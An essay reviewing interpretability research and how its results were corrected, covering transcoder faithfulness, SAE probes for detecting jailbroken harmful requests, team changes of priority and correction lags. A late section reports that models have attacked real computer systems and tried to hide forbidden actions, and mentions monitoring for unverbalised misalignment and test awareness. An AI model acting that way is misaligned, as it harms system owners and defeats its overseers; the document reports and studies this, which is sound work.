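A week after the attention paper, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which a transcoder gets the right answers by the wrong method. The original model takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

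|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on varied lists learned this solution. Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data, in one experiment 5% of the time. The transcoder added a feature that recognised the whole list:

contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, then p · x is 3 for the repeated list, the ReLU gives 1, and the feature correctly outputs p. One active feature replaces three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. But the original model doesn't treat this list specially. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the original model lowers only the first output, while the memorised feature, acting alone, lowers all three to 0.9.

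This difference shows up in the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original. Olah added a penalty for mismatches between the two, and the memorised feature disappeared, though some other features stayed slightly distorted. He didn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition blurs their Jacobians. A transcoder could also reduce the penalty artificially, with features that have large weights but are barely active.

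The note qualifies the March papers but doesn't correct any particular claim in them. The papers had already warned about faithfulness, but Olah was more critical of the team's judgement. He wrote that moving from autoencoders to transcoders was a radical change, because it meant modelling computation instead of representation, and that "certainly, I underappreciated this". An autoencoder with awkward features makes a model harder to understand, but an unfaithful transcoder can mislead. Language models also memorise some text, so finding a memorised feature in a real transcoder doesn't show whether the model or the transcoder memorised it.

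Olah thought that transcoders could differ only so much from the original model's computation, because they have to match the model after every layer. That is less reassuring for cross-layer transcoders, where an early feature can directly supply a later layer's output.

### Outside criticism of cross-layer transcoders

Nine weeks after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of open models, so outsiders could test the method. Several groups later published replications. The most direct criticism is *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which began as a one-week project and later appeared at ICML 2026.

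Its researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer detect differences. One of them, ReLU(a − b − 1), outputs 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

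They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly with eight features, all in the first layer. These features acted as a lookup table, mapping the inputs to the final answer in one step. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the real two-step method.

The researchers blamed the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all a feature's output directions joined into one vector. A feature that writes to four layers with length 1 in each has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate features would have a total of 4, so skipping steps lowers the penalty.

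Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a version of this in March. For a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. They valued the shorter graphs but warned that Copenhagen and Denmark features might reinforce each other in the original model, and that their graph would hide this.

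The evidence from real language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of the critics' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders did not have this imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the two methods produced different graphs of how the model recites the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph included general features for lists of verbs. These features also activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering against them changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling".

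This makes the per-layer account more believable, but the critics acknowledged that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma and that the cross-layer graph could be right. The fix they prefer, a separate penalty for each layer a feature writes to, is also unproven. A commenter who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

Because cross-layer transcoders tend to leave steps out, the March finding of a "Texas" step in the Dallas example is fairly safe, especially since swapping that step changed Haiku's answer. The supposed shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because a transcoder that skips steps could show that shortcut even if Haiku always went through Texas.

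### The multilingual finding, checked again

The September 2025 update returned to a result from Lindsey and colleagues, who had argued that Haiku represents many ideas in the same way across languages. They took paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and divided the number of features active in both versions of a text by the number active in either. If 40 features are shared and 80 appear in total, the overlap is 0.5. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, and more in Haiku than in a smaller model.

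Jermyn and Gurnee found that this overlap grows with the length of the text. This may be because the model represents the text's meaning more fully as it processes more of it. But the growth could also be an artefact of stray activations or of features that track position, in which case the overlap would be weaker evidence of shared meaning.

They compared the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more, even though first and last sentences have the same average length. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. The second comparison is more convincing because features that merely track position should have raised the overlap for unrelated text too.

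The note therefore supports and extends the original finding. It also means that overlap scores from different studies can be compared only if the texts are of similar length.

Other follow-ups used the method without re-examining the papers. In an August 2025 note, for example, Kauvar traced why Haiku said it didn't know the square root of 27 when told to act as a preschool student.

### What the March pages tell readers

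A February 2026 copy of *Circuit Tracing* has no notice about any of this work. Its section on attention still ends with a call for new methods, although the team had published one in July 2025. A June 2026 copy of the companion paper has no notice at the top, beside the multilingual result or in the limitations section.

Lindsey and colleagues described the method as a "stepping stone" and expected to publish significantly different methods. Readers can learn from this to expect changes, but not where to find them or which results to treat more carefully.

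Subscribers to the site's feed were better informed than they had been in July 2023. The copy relayed by RSS Parrot has separate entries for four technical follow-ups between 25 July and 7 August 2025, including the attention paper and Olah's note, described as "When transcoders go awry." The September entry lists only features and in-context learning, so subscribers had to open the update to learn that the team had checked the multilingual result.

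## Team progress posts that change a research programme

A research team can lose confidence in a method without finding a mistake in any of its papers. Teams usually announce this in a progress post, a report on unfinished work that includes failures and changes of plan. Such a post changes how much readers should expect from the method, but it isn't an erratum, because every earlier statement may still be true. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. Anthropic's team announced a broader change of direction in December 2026.

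### From better autoencoders to useful ones

DeepMind's team posts its updates as a series on LessWrong. The first, from spring 2024, included Senthooran Rajamanoharan's tests of ghost grads. Those tests could show which of two autoencoders was better, but not whether either was useful.

A year later the team tested SAEs on a *downstream task*, a job that people would want done even if they had no interest in interpretability. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that they chose this approach because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems such as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already make something new possible.

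### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some requests included a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get a model to comply when it would normally refuse. The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and their own Gemma Scope autoencoders.

Their baseline was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations x that they trained on labelled examples:

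score = w · x + b

The SAE version used the strengths fᵢ of only k chosen features:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ + b

If the dictionary had a clean feature for harmful intent, k = 1 would be enough. The researchers expected the linear probe to perform better on familiar data because it could use all the information in the activations. But they thought the SAE probe would generalize better to new kinds of data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn spurious patterns in its training set.

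They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, which included harmful requests from one public dataset, harmless requests from another, and four jailbreaks. The *out-of-distribution* test had 3,850 prompts from other datasets and two jailbreaks not used in training. Both sets also included innocent requests about harmful text, such as to count its words or, in the new data, to list synonyms, so a probe that reacted only to violent vocabulary would fail.

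The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Probe | Familiar data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction after fine-tuning on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |
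| Several SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| One SAE feature | Did not fit the training set | Worse, though close in some cases |

The results were the opposite of what the team had predicted. On new data, a probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for a probe on the activations. The autoencoder had probably discarded information that mattered little on familiar prompts. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and linear probes.

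The post is informal, and its summary and body sometimes disagree. Smith and colleagues call the loss from reconstruction significant in the summary and slight in the body. They also write in the summary that fitting the training set took about 20 features, but in the body that five or more largely closed the gap to the linear probe. Neither discrepancy changes which method performed better.

### What the test could establish

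The researchers' caveats included that SAEs had helped the linear probes they were compared with. One of the SAE features that best separated the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such formatting differences before the final comparison, so the probes couldn't learn them either. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simple methods, without an SAE, to find similar flaws in datasets.

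It was also unclear why the SAE probes had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help. The dictionary may lack the right concepts, which better training might fix. Or it may represent misleading patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case sparsity wouldn't help a probe select the real ones.

The choice of task also limited the result. The linear probe scored 0.999, so the experiment could hardly have shown that SAEs were better, only that they were worse or about equal. The size of the gap is still informative, since a good dictionary should have come closer to the probe's score.

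Smith and colleagues therefore also cited other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They concluded that SAEs and related methods, including transcoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. The post appeared in the same week as Anthropic's circuit tracing papers, which depend on transcoders.

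### Why Anthropic's classifiers did better

Five months earlier, Anthropic's team had reached a more encouraging result. *Using dictionary learning features as classifiers* (October 2024) reported a preliminary comparison of classifiers that used SAE features with classifiers that used raw activations to detect misuse of biology. By DeepMind's account, the features had a slight advantage.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, March 2025 |
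| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Misuse of biology | Harmful intent, with jailbreaks |
| Training examples | Synthetic | Existing datasets with added jailbreaks |
| Dictionary | Extra biology text in some training runs | Further training on chats |
| Benefit from taking each feature's maximum over the prompt | Significant | Small |

The last row is probably the most important. A feature has a strength of zero when its topic is absent, so its maximum over a prompt shows whether the topic came up anywhere. If one sentence in a long message mentions a pathogen, the maximum will reflect it, but a classifier that uses only the last token will miss it unless the model has carried the information forward to that token. A raw activation mixes many topics, so its maximum is less useful.

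In DeepMind's task, the model seems to have gathered the evidence at the end of the user's turn, so taking the maximum across tokens could add little. A stronger baseline might also have removed Anthropic's advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features with the maximum did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

The dictionaries also differed. Anthropic trained some of its autoencoders on more biology text to get better biology features. DeepMind tried something similar by adding the prompts from its probing task to the SAE's further training, but saw no significant difference. The two results are therefore compatible. SAE features can help when the evidence is scattered through a prompt and the dictionary covers the topic well, which is much narrower than the claim that they make better classifiers in general.

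### Misleading measures of progress

Other researchers had already warned that common scores made SAEs look too good. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading SAE into a language model usually reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He thought many people outside the field didn't realise this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale.

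For example, suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 when researchers zero out one layer's activations and to 2.3 when they replace them with an SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 7.7 of the 8.0 points lost by zeroing, or 96%. The remaining 0.3 can still be a large gap, because it can take a great deal of extra training to reduce a good model's loss by that much.

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem with scores for how well people or models can explain features. The usual score is an average over the dictionary, which gives a rare feature as much weight as one that is active on every token. They recommended also weighting each feature's score sᵢ by how often it is active, pᵢ:

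weighted score = Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

A dictionary might have 990 clear features, each scoring 0.9 and active on one token in 1,000, and ten obscure ones, each scoring 0.1 and active on every token. The unweighted average score is 0.89, but weighting by how often each feature is active lowers it to 0.17. Someone who inspects the active features on a typical sentence will mostly see the obscure ones.

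*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the same team as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, adds that better reconstruction may not lead to better results on practical tasks. Early results in a post a few months before had encouraged the team, but the gains kept disappearing when they looked for stronger baselines. Their conclusions are not fully independent of DeepMind's, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

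### Researchers who still defended SAEs

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, raised the most detailed objections in the comments on LessWrong. Marks argued that sparse probing doesn't test whether an SAE has decomposed a model's activations correctly. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that uses a few sensible concepts isn't necessarily more reliable than one that uses everything. On this view, the experiment revealed a limit of interpretability for this kind of task, and blaming SAEs in particular was a mistake.

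Marks preferred tests in which people use their understanding of the features. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues worked with a classifier that predicted people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They could identify the gender features and remove them without labelled examples that separated gender from occupation, which few other methods can do. However, deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks conceded that this made the demonstration less convincing.

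One member of DeepMind's team replied that the probing result was only part of the reason for the change. SAEs had many other known faults, this person said, and their few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovering things. If the method were as good as people had hoped, finding uses for it shouldn't be so hard. Team members disagreed about how much weight the probing experiment deserved.

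Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because the researchers had started with a human concept and looked for it inside the model. The model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the human one, so an SAE could capture it correctly and still score badly against human labels. The commenter suggested predicting what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse. That would better test whether SAEs describe the model, but it wouldn't help a company that needs to detect requests its own rules define as harmful.

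By the end of the exchange, Marks and a DeepMind researcher agreed that SAEs resemble other unsupervised methods, such as clustering, and probably don't recover a model's true directions. They differed mainly in what they had hoped SAEs would do. Marks had always treated them as approximate tools, and so had less to reconsider after the results.

### Evidence after the March 2025 post

Some results still favour SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* reports that classifiers using SAE features beat those using the original activations and show promise across languages. Stronger baselines have often erased such gains, so it is worth checking which baselines each SAE classifier was compared with.

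Anthropic's researchers have continued to use SAEs mainly for discovery. When a model has behaved badly, they search the transcript for active features, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson reported that this is difficult because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or particular words.

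They tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest feature was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. The experiment compared two kinds of SAE, so it doesn't answer DeepMind's question of whether a simpler method would be enough.

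Two essays from late 2026 question the need for SAEs on different grounds. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposed, as a working hypothesis, that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition, and that people can understand most neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have different roles on different occasions. For example, one they studied adds the word "John" both for a password-cracking program and for a Gospel writer.

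DeepMind's team moved further from its original programme in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described a change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the team would judge its work by measurable tasks on current models. The March post had changed the team's view of one method, and the team now applied the same demand for practical results to all of its research.

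### Anthropic's priorities in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic's team had been optimistic when it set out its priorities in January 2024. Olah, Carter and colleagues planned to concentrate on three areas over the coming months, citing the team's growth and its recent success with dictionary learning (the training of SAEs). In the same update, the team reported that it had extracted features from models with billions of parameters, including features that responded to the same concept in many languages.

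The update also contained a doubt similar to one DeepMind raised 14 months later. Jermyn, Templeton and three colleagues had applied dictionary learning to small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They found features that looked like templates for different ways of drawing each digit, but couldn't tell whether these were the network's true features or just clusters of similar images. Accurate reconstruction required either almost as many features as images or many active features per image. The researchers left open the possibility that features are merely a useful abstraction.

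In December 2026, Lindsey described the team's historical aim as fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team no longer focuses mainly on this and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. It still does some basic science, including research on how models think and how training generalises.

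The first reason Lindsey gives for the change is that the team faces new demands. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write out may reveal less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

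These are good reasons to change priorities, but they differ from DeepMind's. Smith and colleagues published a comparison in which SAEs did worse than the alternatives, and explained how it had lowered their expectations. A greater need for practical safety work would justify Anthropic's change even if complete decomposition were going well. Readers therefore learn less about how far the old programme succeeded from Anthropic's reasons than from DeepMind's results.

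### Links from the earlier papers

Anthropic's two best-known SAE papers have no notice at the top directing readers to the later doubts, judging by an August 2026 copy of *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and a July 2026 copy of *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The team revived its digest of new comments in January 2024 and included a heading for *Towards Monosemanticity*, but that was more than a year before DeepMind's negative results.

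Neither paper needs an erratum because of this. Templeton and colleagues set out to show that SAEs could find interpretable features in a large commercial model, and a linear probe's success at detecting harmful requests doesn't contradict that. But people may cite the paper as evidence that SAEs are useful for safety, and a link to the later tests would help them. The team had a chance to add one in May 2026, when the paper appeared on arXiv with its original date of May 2024.

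DeepMind's readers can find later posts more easily because LessWrong links the posts in a series to one another. The contents page for the series, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, lists the second update with "Negative Results" in its title, so even people who only skim the list learn the outcome. LessWrong also curated the post, partly because it reported negative results and explained how far they had changed the team's views. However, the automatic links follow the order of the series, so a reader who finishes the full version of the first update and clicks through to the next post reaches a job advertisement, and must click again to reach the negative results.

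## How long corrections took and whether readers could see them

Authors or critics corrected, reinterpreted or disputed a result in twelve cases at Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread. Corrections took between 27 days and nearly a year and a half, and the fastest weren't always the easiest to find. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's feed, which lists the day a page first appeared but not later edits, so corrections that authors made on the original page are hard to date.

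| Result | Published | Corrected or changed | Days | Kind of change | Found by | Notice on the original page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equation in Distill's momentum article | 2017 | Undated | Unknown | Erratum | A reader | Credit at the foot, without naming the equation |
| Explanation of adversarial examples | 6 May 2019 | 6 Aug 2019 | 92 | Reinterpretation, minor erratum | Outside researchers | Citations in the revised paper |
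| Composition diagram in the 2021 framework paper | 22 Dec 2021 | Probably Feb to May 2023 | 422–518 | Erratum | Apparently the team | Box above the diagram |
| Claim about one-layer models in the same paper | 22 Dec 2021 | Not corrected | Open | Disputed claim | An outside critic | None |
| Regular shapes in toy models | 14 Sep 2022 | By 24 May 2023 | At most 252 | Reinterpretation | The team | Comment at the foot |
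| Middle range in the double descent paper | 5 Jan 2023 | 18 July 2023 | 194 | Reinterpretation | The team | None |
| Attention head superposition | 24 May 2023 | 18 July 2023 | 55 | Reinterpretation | The team | None |
| Ghost grads | 23 Jan 2024 | 21 Mar 2024 | 58 | Changed advice | The team | At the top of the note |
| Beta1 and pruning | 23 Feb 2024 | 21 Mar 2024 | 27 | Changed advice | The team | Above the advice |
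| Tanh penalty | 23 Feb 2024 | 27 Jan 2025 | 339 | Changed advice | The team | None |
| Starting weights for autoencoders | 27 Jan 2025 | Undated | Unknown | Erratum | Not stated | Beneath the authors' names |
| Unused weights in *Circuit Tracing* | 27 Mar 2025 | 21 Aug 2026 | 512 | Mild reinterpretation | The team | Unknown |

The longest exact lag, 512 days, concerns *virtual weights*, which measure one feature's direct effect on another. *Circuit Tracing* reported that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the two features they joined were never active together. It suggested that these were interference weights, by-products of superposition that are useless or harmful to the model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) admitted that Anthropic's team had suggested this "without further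 evidence". They didn't withdraw the idea, which may well be right. They trained a one-layer transformer in which they could examine such weights properly, and scored each weight by how much it affected the output and whether it helped.

### Faster changes to notes than to papers

The median of the seven exact lags is 92 days. With the two approximate lags included, the median is between 92 and 194 days.

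Anthropic's team mostly changed its informal notes sooner than its papers. Changes to the notes took 27, 55, 58 and 339 days. In the papers, the change concerning the double descent result took 194 days, and those concerning the diagram and the unused weights each took well over a year.

The correction lag at this site may mostly reflect how soon the team next had a reason to work on the same question. Researchers who post an informal note are usually still running experiments on the subject, so they are well placed to discover their mistakes. Follow-ups that corrected nothing arrived on a similar schedule. In the April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey returned to a jailbreak from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* 33 days after that paper came out. Later notes on attention, faithfulness and multilingual features followed the March 2025 papers by 126, 133 and 186 days.

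Quick corrections weren't always visible to readers. The team changed its view of attention head superposition in 55 days but left the original note unchanged. It took more than a year to correct the composition diagram, and it put the notice directly above the diagram.

### The mistakes missing from the sample

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how fast the venues correct mistakes, because the lag can be measured only for mistakes that have been corrected. At least four known problems remain uncorrected: the claim about one-layer models, two slips in Distill's momentum article and an apparently faulty formula in the January 2025 recipe for autoencoders. If these four are counted as long lags, the median rises to 339 days. Including mistakes that nobody has noticed would probably raise it further.

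The average lag before correction can make the worse venue look better, because it leaves out mistakes that were never corrected. Suppose two journals each publish 40 mistakes. The first corrects ten after two months and never notices the rest. The second corrects ten after two months and another 20 after two years. The average lag is two months at the first journal and almost 17 months at the second, though the second corrected three times as many mistakes.

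Recent papers also distort the measured lags, because a paper from May 2026 can't yet have been corrected more than about seven months after publication. Authors will therefore seem to fix recent work quickly until the slower corrections are published.

### Why the team found most of the problems

Anthropic's researchers seem to have found eight of the ten problems on their own site, partly because they have the code, the models and the time. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights. The researchers would probably have found most of these mistakes wherever they had published, so publishing on the site probably didn't help much.

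Only one of the ten clearly came from an outsider, and it is the only one the team has never corrected. Anthropic mentioned the critic's example of a one-layer model in its May 2023 update and called it "interesting computation one might not have naively expected". A reader would take this for a discovery about transformers and wouldn't learn that the example contradicted a statement in the team's own paper. One case isn't enough to conclude that the team treats outside criticism differently, and since Olah had agreed to add a clarification, the team may have forgotten to do it.

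Three independent replication attempts did not catch the problem in the double descent paper by Henighan and colleagues. Stanislav Fort reproduced some of the experiments as an internal check. Jermyn's outside replication found the same messy middle range. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made them less sparse, and still found very similar arrangements.

None of the three reported that the middle range came from failed training. A replication that copies the training procedure also copies its faults. But Jermyn reported much larger errors in the middle range than the paper did, and had worked from preliminary results, so the authors may have known about the discrepancy from the start. If so, much of the 194-day lag came after the first sign of a problem.

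### Whether the format shortens the lag

The best argument that an informal outlet helps corrections get published is in the standard introduction to Anthropic's updates. In July 2023, for example, the team explained that it was sharing some minor points because it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about them". Its new explanation of the double descent result took a few paragraphs, and no journal would have wanted it as an article. Without an informal outlet, the team might never have replaced the original explanation.

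The argument works less well for attention head superposition. The team published the original claim in the same kind of informal note, so if it had published only papers, it might never have published either the mistake or the correction. Informal notes speed up the publication of both mistakes and corrections, so comparing only correction times would count just the benefit.

To test the effect properly, researchers would have to start with published claims instead of known corrections. They could randomly sample claims from Transformer Circuits papers and from conference papers on similar subjects, matched by year, readership and access to code. Independent specialists would check every claim. The researchers would then record when anyone first reported each mistake and when, if ever, it was corrected. Both dates are needed because the format can mostly affect only the time between the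 report and the correction.

They would also need a method that handles uncorrected mistakes. The usual one, the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. The share of mistakes still uncorrected after time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all correction times tᵢ up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of mistakes that are uncorrected and still under observation just before time tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that authors correct at that time. Suppose a sample has ten mistakes and authors correct one on day 30, leaving 90% uncorrected. Another mistake is in a paper that is only 60 days old, so it leaves the calculation on day 60. If authors correct one of the remaining eight on day 90, the uncorrected share falls to 0.9 × 7/8, or about 79%. The calculation uses the newer paper's 60 days of data without assuming whether or when its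 mistake will be corrected.

Matching authors would be harder than matching papers, because Anthropic's team has worked on the same questions for years with many researchers, while a conference paper may come from a student who has since moved on. A comparison with another large team that publishes mainly at conferences would be fairer. Someone other than the authors should also decide which later changes count as corrections.

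### How regularly the updates appeared

If a team saves small corrections for its next update, how long they take depends partly on when that update comes out. Anthropic published 19 updates between 24 May 2023 and 30 June 2026. The median gap was 35 days, so "monthly" was usually a fair description. But the team published none for 189 days after July 2023, or for 187 days between 26 November 2025 and 1 June 2026.

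A finding is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, simply because the long gap covers more days. If researchers make a finding on a random day and wait for the next update, and gᵢ is the length of each gap, the average wait is

Σ gᵢ² / (2 Σ gᵢ)

That gives about 52 days for these 18 gaps. If every gap were 35 days, it would give 17 or 18 days. The two long breaks account for most of the difference.

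The team could still edit old pages during both breaks, and it published other work, including *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023 and *HeadVis* in May 2026. The breaks don't prove that the team delayed a correction. But while the updates are suspended, it may have no obvious place to publish a point too small for its own page.

The updates continued after June 2026. Ayonrinde and Lindsey published their improved Jacobian lens in the October update, but there is no sign of an update for July, August, September or November. At least some of the team's other news appeared on separate pages, including the paper by Turner and colleagues in August and Lindsey's statement of priorities at the start of December.

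Subscribers to Anthropic's feed couldn't tell what was in the early updates. The first six entries had the same description, "A collection of small updates from the Anthropic Interpretability Team," including those for July 2023 and March 2024, in which the team changed its mind about several results. Since June 2024, every entry has named at least some of the topics. The July 2025 entry, for instance, mentions that the team was revisiting *A Mathematical Framework*. The newer descriptions are more useful, but subscribers still couldn't tell from "dictionary learning optimization techniques" that the team had reversed its verdict on the tanh penalty.

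### Where on the page readers find a notice

Once a notice appears beside a claim, almost all later readers of that claim will see the notice. Its exact position matters in a Circuits Update, which can contain many separate notes, because readers often follow a link straight to one heading and never see the top of the page. In the February 2024 update, Anthropic's team put its notices about beta1, pruning and ghost grads directly under the headings of the affected notes, where these readers will see them.

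A notice beside a claim doesn't reach people who have already read the claim. It also doesn't reach someone who relies on the abstract, if the error is in a diagram halfway through the paper.

A comment at the end of a paper has room for new plots and an explanation, but readers see it only if they read to the end. A short notice beside the claim, with a link to a longer comment, works best, as with the composition diagram. The comment on regular shapes in toy models has no such notice, so a reader who goes straight to the section on geometry won't know that the explanation has changed.

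A separate post can reach earlier readers who follow the site, but web links work in one direction, so people who start from the original post may never find it. Useful extensions have the same problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey designed their lens so that people can swap it in for the original lens without changing anything else, but users of the original lens must first hear about it.

Neither venue seems to have published figures on how many readers noticed a correction. Only a small share of readers opened Distill's notebooks. More might click on a link to a correction, since checking one is quicker than running code, but the small share suggests that a notice should include the correction's main point rather than rely on readers to follow a link.

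### Two-way links and Crossmark

Established journals usually have rules for linking corrections to articles. Cambridge University Press promises in *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals* that every notice will be free to read and that the notice and the article will link to each other. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, authors have to remember to add the link from the article to the correction themselves, and in at least three cases they didn't.

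Cambridge also uses different names for different notices. A *corrigendum* corrects the authors' mistake and an *erratum* corrects the publisher's. An *addendum* adds important information but must not contradict the article. An *expression of concern* warns readers when an investigation into an article's reliability is inconclusive or will take a long time. A *retraction* is usually for an article so seriously flawed that readers shouldn't rely on its findings.

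These categories work well for errata such as the faulty diagram, but only three of the twelve cases are plain errata. If authors come to doubt their explanation while their measurements remain accurate, a corrigendum seems too strong, and an addendum can't contradict the original. They would probably publish the new explanation as another article, and Cambridge's policy wouldn't require the old article to link to it. Journals may therefore handle reinterpretations no better than Anthropic does.

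Publishers can also make the links readable by software. A publisher registers an article's DOI with Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications. When it issues a correction, it sends Crossref a record linking the correction to the article. *Crossmark*, a Crossref service, puts a "check for updates" button on the article's web page and in the PDF. Clicking it shows the article's current status and any notices the publisher has supplied.

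The button in the PDF lets readers check a downloaded paper for later corrections, which a notice on a web page can't do. Someone who downloaded a paper in January can click the button in June and find a correction from March, even if the file hasn't changed. But readers have to think of clicking it, and it shows only the information the publisher has sent.

| | Distill | Transformer Circuits Thread | Cambridge journals |
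| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOI for each article | Yes | None in the headers of its papers | Yes |
| Public record of edits | Full file history on GitHub | A change log on at least one paper | Formal notices |
| Link from the article to a correction | At the discretion of authors or moderators | At the authors' discretion | Promised for every notice |
| Crossmark | Not mentioned in the author guide | Not without DOIs | At many journals |

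Distill came closer to the journal standard because it was registered with Crossref. When its editors revised the journal's review policy, they announced the change on the front page and linked to the earlier version. Authors had no similar duty to announce changes to their articles.

Anthropic could add two-way links without joining any registry, since it controls both pages. DOIs would be more useful for outside readers, because citation software could use them to look up a paper's status.

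Cambridge's policy promises corrections but includes no data on how long they take, so it can't show that journals correct mistakes faster. It sets no deadline for authors or editors. Under the policy, journals should publish corrigenda and errata "where possible" in the next available issue, which could mean a wait of several months at a quarterly, while Anthropic's team can correct a page the same afternoon.

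LessWrong's automatic series links are a simpler form of two-way linking. For example, they connect *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to Google DeepMind's negative results from March 2025. But if a post corrected one from several years earlier, its author would still have to add a notice by hand.

### What later authors mention

Later work on attention heads gives mixed evidence about whether authors learn of a change. Greenspan and Wynroe knew about the July 2023 reinterpretation. In January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly referred back to the team's earlier discussion without mentioning the reinterpretation. All three had worked on the original note or the reinterpretation, so they can't have left it out because they were unaware of it.

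He and colleagues cited the January 2024 model, which avoids the problem in the May note. But a reader who went from their paper to the January update, and from there to the May note, could reach the doubtful example without seeing a warning. These works are far too few to estimate how often citing authors miss a change.

Anyone can count how many authors cite a paper after its retraction without mentioning the retraction, but the equivalent rate for reinterpreted notes could be higher or lower. A retraction normally means that readers should stop relying on the findings, whereas an author may have good reason to cite the May 2023 note, since its diagrams are still accurate and the question it raised is still open. Citing the note without a warning is therefore less serious than citing a retracted paper without one. However, authors who cite a retracted paper can usually find a linked notice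 on its page, while those who read only the May note will find no such notice.

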